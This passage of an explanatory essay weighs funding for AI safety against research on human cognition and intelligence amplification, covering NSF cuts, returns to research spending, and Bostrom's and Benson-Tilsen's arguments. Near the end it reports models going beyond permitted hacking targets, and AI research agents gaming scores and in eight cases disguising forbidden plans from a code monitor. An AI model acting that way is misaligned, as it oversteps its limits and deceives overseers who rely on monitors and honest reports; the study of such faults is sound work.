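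- The Senate committee's leaders released a bill in mid-November that would give NSF about $8.8 billion, slightly more than in 2026. The report language explicitly rejects the closure, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. On 17 November the chair had not yet said when, or whether, the committee would meet to debate it, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) notes.
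- A temporary law kept the government running at that point, and it was due to expire on 11 December.

Past practice suggests that Congress will settle on a figure well above the request. For 2026, it gave all five agencies covered by the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested. But a good total budget for NSF would not necessarily save SBE, because NSF shrank the directorate in a year when the agency's total budget was fine. Much may depend on the lawsuit, in which plaintiffs including the Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences argue that NSF can't lawfully close the directorate without giving reasons or consulting the board that Congress created for such decisions.

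For anyone who wants to move money towards research on the mind, this episode is encouraging in one respect. An agency shifted $860 million, about 12% of its research account, within two years and without any new appropriation. A sympathetic government could presumably do the same in the other direction. But the next government could then reverse it just as quickly, which is a serious weakness for work like the ten-year programme on the brain's wiring. (The cuts may also serve as a natural experiment on whether this research affects the risk from AI.)

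### Scientists move more slowly than money

A government can change a budget in a year, but researchers have spent a decade or more learning one subject. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers asked how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics. NIH is a good place to study this because scientists choose their own topics in most of its competitions, but it also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications on those.

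Myers compared the subject of each scientist's earlier work with the subject of each targeted call, and looked at who applied. Scientists are more likely to apply when the topic is close to their own work and when more money is on offer. He combined these two effects to estimate how much extra funding makes up for a given distance from a scientist's own subject. He also accounted for competition, because a generous call attracts more applicants and so lowers each one's chance of winning.

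Myers found that even a small change in scientists' direction required substantial extra funding, and concluded that the switching costs of science are large. But the scientists who pursued targeted grants also appeared to be more productive, perhaps by enough to cover the additional cost.

The scientists he studied were all in biomedicine and mostly moved between neighbouring topics. Moving a machine-learning engineer into research on human memory would be a much bigger change, so his estimate probably understates what that would cost. It probably overstates the cost of paying people who already work on the subject. A philanthropic funder distributing a few million dollars in a round, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, can look for those people one at a time. A national programme worth hundreds of millions would soon run out of them and have to recruit from other fields or train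 students.

Training takes years, and funding can stop growing before the students finish, as it did after the last great expansion of American biomedical research. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled NIH's budget from a little under $14 billion to about $27 billion. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the results in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). Universities had responded to the boom by building laboratories and taking on more young researchers, who all still needed grants when the budget stopped growing and inflation began to erode it. About three in ten applications for NIH research projects succeeded during the doubling, but by 2006 only about two in ten did. Young scientists, who had the least to fall back on, fared particularly badly.

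The doubling paid for a great deal of research, and nothing in this history suggests that NIH should have stayed small. The problems came from the speed of the rise and the sudden stop. Doubling a budget in five years requires about 15% growth a year, while doubling it in ten requires about 7%, which gives universities more time to see whether the money will last. Freeman and Van Reenen favoured steadier growth for that reason. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years will find this slower pace frustrating because they want results before then.

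Small fields are the most exposed to sudden changes in funding. The consciousness scientists who asked for a very small redistribution of the world's research budgets could see their funding double in a single year, with few experienced people to supervise the newcomers. One way to keep a later cut from stopping projects halfway is to pay for each grant in full when it begins. NIH wants to do this for all its new competing grants in 2027. Members of Congress have worried because the agency can support fewer investigators each year while the change takes effect.

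Restoring SBE would avoid most of these problems. Its psychologists and cognitive scientists already study the mind, so nobody would have to pay them to change subject, and returning to an earlier budget is less disruptive than doubling one. Congress would have to vote for it, and NSF would also have to rebuild the staff who choose the grants. But $150 million a year is less than a quarter of what NSF wants to spend on AI, and if the government hesitates to restore that much, it is unlikely to match Microsoft's spending.

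## How does macrostrategy decide which research should come first?

Restoring NSF's social science directorate would cost little compared with AI, but that doesn't show that the next dollar should go there rather than to a brain atlas or an AI safety laboratory. People who work on macrostrategy have a standard way to compare what the next dollar would achieve in different fields. They also consider the order in which technologies arrive, because a technology that would be safe if it came second can be dangerous if it comes first. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same project.

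### What the next dollar buys

The standard comparison rates a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and 80,000 Hours have both used this three-factor model to choose causes, as *Estimating the cost effectiveness of research* notes. In its quantitative form, each factor is a ratio:

- Importance is the good that people would do by solving a given share of the problem.
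- Tractability is the share of the problem they would solve by raising spending by a given percentage.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar raises spending.

Multiplying the three leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness depends only on current spending, *S*, since a dollar is a much larger share of a small budget. If importance times tractability is a constant, *k*, the next dollar does *k*/*S* of good. (This is not the *k* of the earlier calculation, which stood for the harm done by AI capabilities spending.) Adding up those dollars gives the benefit of putting a further sum *d* into the field:

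benefit = *k* × ln(1 + *d*/*S*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a field's budget always yields 0.69*k*, whether the doubling costs ten million dollars or ten billion.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, used the term "law of logarithmic returns" for the pattern in which each tenfold rise in cost buys about the same amount of progress. His explanation starts from the enormous differences in difficulty between research problems. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and that the hard ones are no more valuable on average. Researchers who start with the cheapest problems get the first ten answers for $10 million, the next ten for $100 million and the last ten for $1 billion.

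Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, but that may not matter much. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all 100 at once. When total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter of what it had been, compared with the fifth that the logarithmic rule predicts.

Some historical evidence supports this too. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that it may have other causes.

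He also shows how to estimate the value of extra research from a field's record. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy each decade, then each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. That makes *k* about 20 months, and doubling the budget would add about 14 months. There is no record of catastrophes avoided per dollar spent on AI risk, so anyone who uses the formula in this debate has to guess *k*.

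### Moving $100 million

Suppose a government wants to move $100 million out of AI safety, and *k* measures the reduction in the risk from AI. The budgets in this example are invented, and *k* starts out the same in every field.

| Change | Budget before | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $100 million from AI safety | $200 million | *k* × ln(100/200) | −0.69*k* |
| Add $100 million to neuroscience | $5 billion | *k* × ln(1 + 100/5,000) | +0.02*k* |
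| Add $100 million to amplification | $10 million | *k* × ln(1 + 100/10) | +2.40*k* |

Moving the money to neuroscience would be a clear mistake, with a net loss of 0.67*k*. Moving it to human intelligence amplification would bring a net gain of 1.7*k*, so the case for that shift looks strong.

But that gain depends on treating amplification as its own field. If the same laboratories were counted as a small part of neuroscience, the $100 million would be added to a budget of just over $5 billion and gain only 0.02*k*, so identical research would look about 120 times less valuable. The loss to AI safety also depends on what the field includes. If the $200 million leaves out work inside AI companies, and the full figure is $1 billion, the loss from the cut would be 0.11*k* rather than 0.69*k*.

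The remedy is to change *k* whenever the field's boundary changes. A narrow field contains fewer problems than a broad one, so doubling its budget should usually achieve less. Suppose amplification has 0.2% of neuroscience's budget and 0.2% of its *k*. Spending the whole $100 million on amplification would then gain about 0.005*k*, roughly a quarter of the gain from spreading it evenly across neuroscience. The gain is smaller because amplification's budget would grow elevenfold, which would use up its easy problems.

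Advocates of amplification would say that its *k* is much larger than its budget suggests, because funders avoid it for being controversial rather than useless. They may be right. With these budgets, moving money from safety to amplification lowers the risk if amplification's *k* is more than about 29% of safety's. For neuroscience, *k* would have to be 35 times safety's. A modest *k* can therefore be enough for a neglected field, but someone still has to show that doubling amplification's budget would reduce the risk from AI by nearly a third as much as doubling safety's.

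The formula is also least reliable for very new fields. As a budget approaches zero, the gain from a fixed grant rises without limit so long as *k* stays above zero, so following the rule would mean funding ideas that nobody funds because they are bad. But Cotton-Barratt thinks early returns may be higher than the rule predicts. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total, which grows faster, in young ones. If a $10 million field followed a square-root rule and had the same return on its next dollar, the $100 million would produce a gain of 4.6*k*, instead of 2.4*k* under the logarithmic rule.

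That would help the case for amplification if the field could use the money, but an elevenfold rise would soon exhaust the supply of trained people. The logarithmic rule also assumes many separate problems, none of which dominates the rest. Strong amplification may depend on one or two difficult steps, and a method for choosing or editing embryos that lacks one of them won't produce any geniuses. A treaty to halt AI similarly fails if one major power refuses to sign. For projects like these, estimating the chance and value of success directly makes more sense than relying on how little others spend.

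### Getting technologies in the right order

The three-factor test treats fields as if they didn't affect one another. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom worried about cases where they do. He doubted that any ban on a commercially attractive technology could be completely effective, but thought people could still influence how fast different technologies developed and perhaps the order in which they arrived. He therefore argued for differential technological development, which in biotechnology would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

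Research on human cognition was part of the idea from the start. Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance as technologies that could reduce many kinds of risk, and thought there was a strong initial case for pursuing them vigorously. He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come early, because he hoped it could help defend the world against dangerous nanotechnology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves. A minister who followed Bostrom's 2002 paper would not have moved money from AI to research on human cognition, because the paper favoured both.

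Bostrom was much more cautious about speed in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he kept the argument about order. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks, for a total of 28%. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can remove the danger from nanotechnology, so the total is 20%. But if superintelligence becomes safer with time, and waiting would cut its risk to 10%, letting nanotechnology come first gives a total of 19%, slightly better than hurrying.

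Bostrom thought the risk from superintelligence would fall over several decades. Researchers would have longer to work on what he called the control problem, how to keep a superintelligence from acting against its makers' wishes, and societies might become wiser and more cooperative. He called the extra research time a very strong consideration against superintelligence arriving extremely early.

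By the same reasoning, amplification as a defence against AI has to come before superintelligence, if there is time for it. Cleverer people could help make superintelligence safer only if they existed before it did. A superintelligence that went well could help people raise their abilities afterwards, but one that went badly might leave nobody to help.

People often object to cuts in AI research by saying that someone else will do the work anyway. Bostrom remarks that scientists almost never raise this point when a government offers them more money. He suspects self-interest, but he also sees how a country could reason this way. If a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone, and the harm will come regardless, the country may as well take the benefit. He answers that even if every feasible technology eventually arrives, it matters when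 it arrives, in whose hands and under what conditions. A cut could therefore be worthwhile even if it only delayed a dangerous system by a few years, provided that private companies didn't replace the lost funding.

### When one technology brings another

Funding a good technology can also speed up a harmful one if the two are linked by what Bostrom calls a technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled when developing the first reliably leads to the second, because the second is either a necessary step towards the first or an obvious next step after it.

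His main example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. If emulations were easier to control than ordinary AI, a government might fund brain scanning in the hope of getting them first. But partial knowledge of the brain could help engineers build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying anyone's mind. If neuromorphic AI were the most dangerous of the three, the funding would have led to the worst outcome. Even a successful emulation project could lead to ordinary AI, and people would then face a second dangerous transition.

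Each aim of human cognition research has different couplings. Brain mapping is the closest to Bostrom's example, since its results could be useful to AI developers long before they help anyone think better. Genetic amplification of intelligence could speed up the selection and engineering of other traits. Removing lead from pipes has no obvious coupling, though children who grow up with healthier brains may become AI engineers. We need historical evidence to judge how much research on the mind has advanced AI, but the possibility that it could is enough to rule out treating "cognition" as a protective technology and "AI" as a dangerous one.

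In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. A missile shield sounds defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Some people have told him that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they could help humans keep up with AI, and others that they are obviously offensive because a company or government could use them to influence people's minds. Britain's £69 million programme on these devices could count as either.

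The 2002 list supports Nielsen's doubts. He expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether such judgements reflect the fears of their time, since many people publicly worried about nanotechnology in 2002 and fewer about superintelligence. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. Like a lock that won't stop a determined burglar, a ban can still be worth having, and public opposition seems to have delayed some nuclear technologies by making them expensive to develop.

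In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen applies the point to intelligence augmentation. It might help against an AI that escapes control, but it might also create opportunities for misuse. A genius who can find a flaw in an AI system's design can perhaps also find one in a city's water supply. Nielsen worries most about how much power a technology gives to whoever has it, as when an AI system perfectly obeys a dictator.

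In the later essay, Nielsen still calls the definition of differential development a useful step. He recommends that funders regularly reassess each line of work and get independent opinions from people with different backgrounds. This seems right. A general transfer of money from AI to human cognition would select research by subject rather than by each project's likely effect, which is what matters.

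### If cleverer people speed up everything

Bostrom accepts the usual objection to amplification, that cleverer people would probably build dangerous AI sooner, but he doesn't think it settles the matter.

He first distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk grows the longer people stay in a situation, like a soldier's risk of being shot while his head is above the parapet. A step risk comes from a transition, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. If the arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, the outcome depends mostly on how well people have prepared, not on how many years they have had.

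Cleverer people would have fewer years before dangerous AI arrived, but they would get more safety work done in each year. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is ten years away at the present pace and that researchers complete three units of safety work a year.

| Effect of enhancement | Years until dangerous AI | Safety work per year | Safety work done in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 30 |
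| Both AI and safety work go twice as fast | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| AI goes twice as fast, safety work three times | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| AI goes twice as fast, safety work one and a half times | 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

If cognitive enhancement speeds up AI capabilities research and safety research equally, advanced AI arrives sooner, but researchers complete the same amount of safety work before it does. That amount changes only if enhancement speeds up one kind of research more than the other.

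Bostrom thinks enhancing human cognition would help AI safety research more than it would help AI development. He expects progress on the control problem to depend on exceptional insight, since nobody can practise on a superintelligence before building one, while AI developers could make up for a lack of brilliance with trial and error. He also thinks more capable people and societies would be more likely to see why the problem matters. However much safety research had been done by the time superintelligence arrived, cleverer people would be in charge, which would help them use the solutions they had and improvise the rest. He tentatively concludes that cognitive enhancement is desirable, at least as far as the existential risk from superintelligence is concerned. He says most of this applies to other ways of making people think better, individually or together, so it could also cover better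 education or institutions.

The conclusion depends on what kind of problem AI safety turns out to be. Bostrom gives the example of a future weapon that would make every war carry a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe. People would need to learn to stop fighting before it arrived, which might take generations. If cognitive enhancement brought the weapon sooner without making that learning much faster, it would do harm. AI may be more like this than he expected in 2014. A slowdown would require treaties and trust between rival governments, and much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models, which take time and computing power as well as insight. But if the supply of chips is the main limit on AI progress, more geniuses might not speed it up much. Neither consideration clearly outweighs the other, which is a good reason to keep calling the conclusion "tentative",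 as Bostrom does.

Even if Bostrom is right, he has compared a world with enhancement only to a world without it, not to one where the same money is spent on safety. In the example, if a grant doubled the pace of safety research without speeding up AI, researchers would complete 60 units in the ten years, more than in any of the enhancement cases. But real grants may increase the pace by far less, and some safety research also makes AI more useful.

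### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord suspected that many objections to raising human intelligence come from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. Their test applies to people who think that changing some quantity would have bad overall consequences. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they have to explain why the present level happens to be the best available. For a quantity that can take many values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were already a local optimum.

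Bostrom and Ord argue that two otherwise reasonable arguments for keeping things as they are fail for safe and affordable cognitive enhancement. The first is that evolution has already found the right level, as it may roughly have done with the size of the human heart. But evolution had to limit brains that used scarce food and had to fit through the birth canal, and both constraints are weaker now. The second is that change is expensive, which might justify the United States keeping its old measures even if metric ones are better. But the costs of changing school lessons to suit enhanced students would come once, while the benefits of enhancement would last.

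Bostrom and Ord add a thought experiment called the double reversal test. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly restores their intelligence. Years later, the chemical begins to disappear, which will leave people smarter than they have ever been. Almost nobody would add more of the chemical to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to keep the extra intelligence in this case, there is a strong case for the same therapy in a world without the chemical.

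That is a good argument for safe enhancement in general, but a much weaker one about AI, which is what tsvibt's three-line version uses it for. A critic can consistently say that lower intelligence would reduce the risk from AI, because people would build dangerous systems later or not at all, and still oppose lowering it because people would lose cures and discoveries. She has no coincidence to explain, because she isn't claiming that the present level is best for AI risk. To answer her, an advocate has to show that cleverer people would advance safety more than they advance AI, which was already the question in Bostrom's analysis. The poisoned water example doesn't help either, because people's reluctance to damage their own brains has very little to do with superintelligence.

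Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that their reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a peak is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Their reasoning therefore applies much better to a modest gain from removing lead than to people seven standard deviations above the mean. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognised, and that opponents can meet its burden of proof in a way they missed.

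If the test is applied to the budget itself, anyone who opposes moving money between AI safety and human cognition research in either direction should explain why the present division is right. That would be hard, because no one chose the division as a whole. It came from separate decisions by legislatures, agencies and donors, most of whom weren't considering how to divide money between the two fields. The present division is therefore probably wrong, but the test doesn't show which field should get more.

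## How has the argument been used against AI safety spending?

Some people who want more money for research on human cognition would take part of it from AI safety. A few of them have worked on AI safety for years and believe that alignment is too hard for today's researchers, and that funders should therefore pay to make people more able. Others think that nobody can make AGI safe before scientists know how it will work, and that funders should pay for basic science until they do. Both views are claims about *s*, the amount by which another million dollars of AI safety spending lowers the risk. If *s* is close to zero, research on human cognition is the better use of the money even if it does very little good.

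### Leaving alignment to cleverer people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among the first to work on alignment, and he thinks the field is nowhere near a solution. In 2023, he said that a new AI safety organisation should pursue human intelligence augmentation, another name for amplification, instead of trying to produce a theory of alignment. When another researcher asked how augmented people would solve the problem, he replied that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes fail. He added that any group that still needed his hints should augment further.

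Yudkowsky's answer makes more sense given his view of the risk. In most research, people can recover from a wrong idea by running another experiment, but he thinks a wrong idea about superintelligence would kill everyone. He therefore wants researchers who can tell beforehand that a plan will fail. He also assumes that someone has already delayed AGI for a while, since amplification takes time.

Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. On the book's website, they explain why they would rather trust enhanced people than machines. They call humans "pre-aligned" because people share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. They add that some very clever people are also very kind, that others have at least a chance of identifying them, and that enhanced researchers might notice their own blind spots. They do not claim on the site that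 this would be easy or certain to work, and they do not call for cuts to alignment research there.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at MIRI, before he took up amplification. His November 2025 essay gives the fullest account of why amplification would lower the risk. One of its main claims is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down takes less understanding than making one that produces usable power. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is likewise much easier to make an AI system that wreaks havoc than one that turns out well for humanity.

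The difference matters more because he expects the first serious mistake with AGI to be the last. People trying to build AGI can learn from failed attempts because they survive them, but people trying to build safe AGI need theory and foresight instead, which take brainpower. He concludes that more brainpower would do more to help people bring about very good outcomes than very bad ones.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. If dangerous AI is 20 good ideas away and safe AI is 50, a society that has ideas twice as fast still reaches dangerous AI first. If safety needs more ideas, that is a good reason to want more of them, but it also makes them more likely to come too late. The argument works better if the extra thinkers mostly work on safety or persuade everyone else to wait, but some of them might build AI instead.

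Benson-Tilsen answers the point about waiting. People say they want AGI because it would bring cures, cheap energy and better science. He argues that if millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and companies would find the risk harder to justify in public. A richer society would also have more time and money for watching AI developers and negotiating treaties. He cites the past few centuries, when industry made people richer while lives grew longer, wars became rarer and welfare became more generous.

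A reader of *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's March 2026 post on funding, objected that people are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to arrive much sooner than a human genius and to be cheaper and easier to control, not because they fear a shortage of clever people. When another reader made a similar point, Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain and urged someone to find out under what conditions AI researchers would stop. His critics seem to have the stronger argument. The wealth that he credits with making society kinder also pays for the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend this year, and those companies expect to make money from AI even in a world with plenty of cures.

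He also hopes that cleverer AI developers would see the danger, and that the rest would lose heart if many obviously abler people told them to stop. Recent history gives limited support for this. The heads of major AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies went on building more capable systems. Perhaps they don't fully believe what they signed, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen would say, but a lack of intelligence doesn't seem to be the main reason they kept building.

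### The charge against funders

Benson-Tilsen criticizes how money is allocated in *New cause area*, writing that "the current priorities are incorrect" because amplification could do so much good. A reader asked him whether moving a dollar from alignment to amplification would lower the risk. He answered that the next dollar is much better spent on a global ban on AGI research, amplification, or both than on more alignment research. He called this a controversial opinion, but suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. He thinks alignment is not remotely on track, and that putting more resources into it "basically doesn't help at the moment".

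This is the clearest case of the argument being used against AI safety spending, but it applies only to alignment research, because Benson-Tilsen's first priority is still slowing AI development. He isn't sure that enhanced people would solve alignment, and thinks they might find some other way to make the world safe.

He thinks that getting strong amplification ten years earlier would lower existential risk by roughly a percentage point, even if AGI is fairly likely to come within 15 years. He doesn't estimate what that speedup would cost. If it cost $1 billion, each million would lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, and taking a million from alignment would make sense only if it did less good there. If it cost $100 million, that threshold would rise to a hundredth of a point. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that alignment grants achieve almost nothing.

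The evidence for that claim is mostly expert opinion. Benson-Tilsen says that a significant portion of alignment researchers agree with him and that prominent optimists won't debate the pessimists. The second point is weak, since people decline debates for many reasons. His decade of experience in the field is stronger evidence, but people who have given up on a problem are not neutral judges of it, and neither are researchers whose salaries depend on its being solvable.

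At least one funder has acted on the case for amplification. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, across all its rounds in 2026. Its round for human self-enhancement and empowerment has $2–4 million, about a tenth of the total. Climate change and animal welfare each have a round of the same size, and the main track has $10–20 million. In its call for applications, the fund says that enhancing intelligence is another way for people to keep pace with AI. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

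The round is a poor example of money leaving AI safety. The fund set it up to support kinds of work it had rarely funded, and did not present it as a judgment of alignment research. Tallinn could have put the same money into the main track, so the round still involved a small tradeoff.

*SFF's HSEE grant round* lists the projects that Benson-Tilsen, one of the round's recommenders, would like to see. He does not have the final say on any grant. Most of the projects are biological, but one is a study of how strong amplification would affect the risk from AGI. He says his own essays leave a lot of work to be done on that question. The study might cost less than a single laboratory project, and it seems sensible to fund it before anyone moves a much larger sum.

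### Should basic science come first?

The other case against AI safety spending is that nobody knows enough about intelligence to say how hard alignment is, or even what the problem will look like. There are at least half a dozen theories of how the mind works, and many people say we don't know yet. Safety researchers mostly study today's language models. If AGI works on different principles, their results may have little to do with it.

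Supporters of the argument compare AI safety spending with research on the symbolic AI of the 1990s, in which programs followed rules that people had written. They argue that if funders had spent a thousand times as much on studying those programs, we would probably know hardly anything more about AGI. They also ask us to suppose that physicists suspected the universe might suddenly end, and a government gave them $10 billion to prevent it. The physicists couldn't start on prevention because they wouldn't know which fundamental theory was true or whether the danger was real, so all the money would go to ordinary physics. On this view, reducing the risk from AGI and doing basic science on the mind are currently the same activity.

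Waiting might do little harm even if AGI turns out to resemble today's models. In ten years, when people understand much better how AGI will be built, they might learn more about safety with a $1 million grant than they could with a billionaire's whole fortune today.

The comparison with symbolic AI is a fair warning, and some of today's safety research will surely turn out to be irrelevant. But AI differs from the physics example, in which nobody is building the thing that might end the universe. Companies are building AI on purpose, and governments can tell them to stop. Someone who doesn't know whether a machine is dangerous can choose not to switch it on. Ignorance about AGI is therefore a reason to spend more on AI safety policy, even if it is a reason to spend less on technical research.

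The case for waiting also depends on having enough time between learning how AGI will be built and building it. Doubling NIH's budget caused trouble even when the increase was spread over five years, and a safety field funded only at the last moment would have less time to train people. Funders could save most of the money and still pay for a small field now, so that someone would know how to spend the rest.

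Even if the argument is right, it doesn't clearly favour research on human minds. More AI capabilities research may be the quickest way to find out how AGI will be built, but that research is what raises the risk. Neuroscience would help only if AGI turns out to work somewhat like the brain, and the people who want basic science first themselves say that nobody knows whether it will.

Researchers can also learn plenty from existing AI systems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted targets, to show whether a model will go beyond them. The company couldn't identify a single root cause, so the research did not fully explain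 the behaviour. But it found a real fault and a way to look for it without needing a theory of the mind.

Today's models could also affect AGI that is built differently. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that the most advanced models already contribute to the development of their successors. The symbolic programs of the 1990s, by contrast, did not write the code for language models. If a model that cuts corners helps design and test the next system, its faults may affect that system even if the architecture is entirely different.

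### Would enhanced people be trustworthy?

A reader of *New cause area* called amplification a highly indirect strategy and thought working on alignment itself was more tractable. Enhanced children would also have to grow up before they could help. The reader suggested first making a safe, aligned AI and then using it to develop amplification faster and more safely. Benson-Tilsen can't accept this plan because he thinks today's researchers will fail at the first step.

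The same reader doubted that clever humans are safely aligned, because people have tribal loyalties and deep biases, and a superintelligent person who kept them could be very destructive. The reader imagined a charity that would offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, but saw that someone would have to define moral improvement. Another commenter thought that the first customers would be rich, driven parents, and that children who had been told since birth that they were superior might have "alignment problems" too.

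A third worried more about how people would treat each other. If Bulgarians enhanced their children and Romanians banned the practice, he expected Bulgarians to look down on Romanians and mistreat them, because people have so often committed atrocities against groups they considered genetically inferior. Others object to reopening the subject at all because of the history of eugenics. Benson-Tilsen replies that he opposes any pressure on people to have or not have children. He expects enhanced children to vary so much that they wouldn't form a separate class, and he wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first and make it cheap for everyone. Those conditions are reasonable, but he can't impose them on any country, including his own.

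One untrustworthy genius is far less dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence. She can't copy herself, she takes decades to grow up, and she lives among people who know her and can stop her. But when people discover that an AI system is untrustworthy, they can retrain it, keep it in a sealed environment, read records of its reasoning or delete it. No free society would allow them to do these things to a researcher.

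A critic of Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal argued that it was the same as AI companies' existing plan to hand alignment over to more intelligent AI, but with more intelligent humans instead. He or she thought it was worse, because people have more ways and stronger incentives to control AI than to control one another. The critic may overestimate how well people could control AI much more intelligent than they are. Still, anyone who wants amplification because there are too few good alignment researchers should consider whether AI could do the research sooner and for less money.

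### AI systems as the extra researchers

According to Anthropic, autonomous AI agents outperformed human researchers in early 2026 on one open problem in alignment, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A broader test came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known faults to reduce in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time:

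1. Four agents surveyed the existing research on the fault.
2. Five others each proposed a way to train it out of the model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it, and they tried again, for up to 48 hours.

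Each fault had three to five tests. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each method's combined score was the geometric mean of its test results, which is lower when the results are uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another would score 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall. A method was also disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

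According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models behaved better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

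For comparison, 28 human researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher earned $150. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

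The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best, while the humans proposed a method once and never saw how it performed. With that many noisy scores, the highest is partly luck. Anthropic's figures for deception, 85% of the gap for the agents and 20% for the humans, also make the difference look larger than it was, because the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues say that they don't regard this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

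One result bears closely on the argument that safety lacks good ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no real difference, so human insight doesn't seem to be what limits work on faults like these. But the people in the study were experienced researchers, not the once-in-history geniuses that advocates of amplification have in mind.

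The researchers also tested the arrangement that would matter most in future, a weaker model aligning a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. But Sonnet was training the model to do well on the same kind of audit that produced both scores, which may have inflated its result. The two models were also almost equally capable by one general index, at 156 and 158, so the experiment shows little about aligning a system far more capable than the model training it.

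The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which an agent trying harder to avoid detection might not do.

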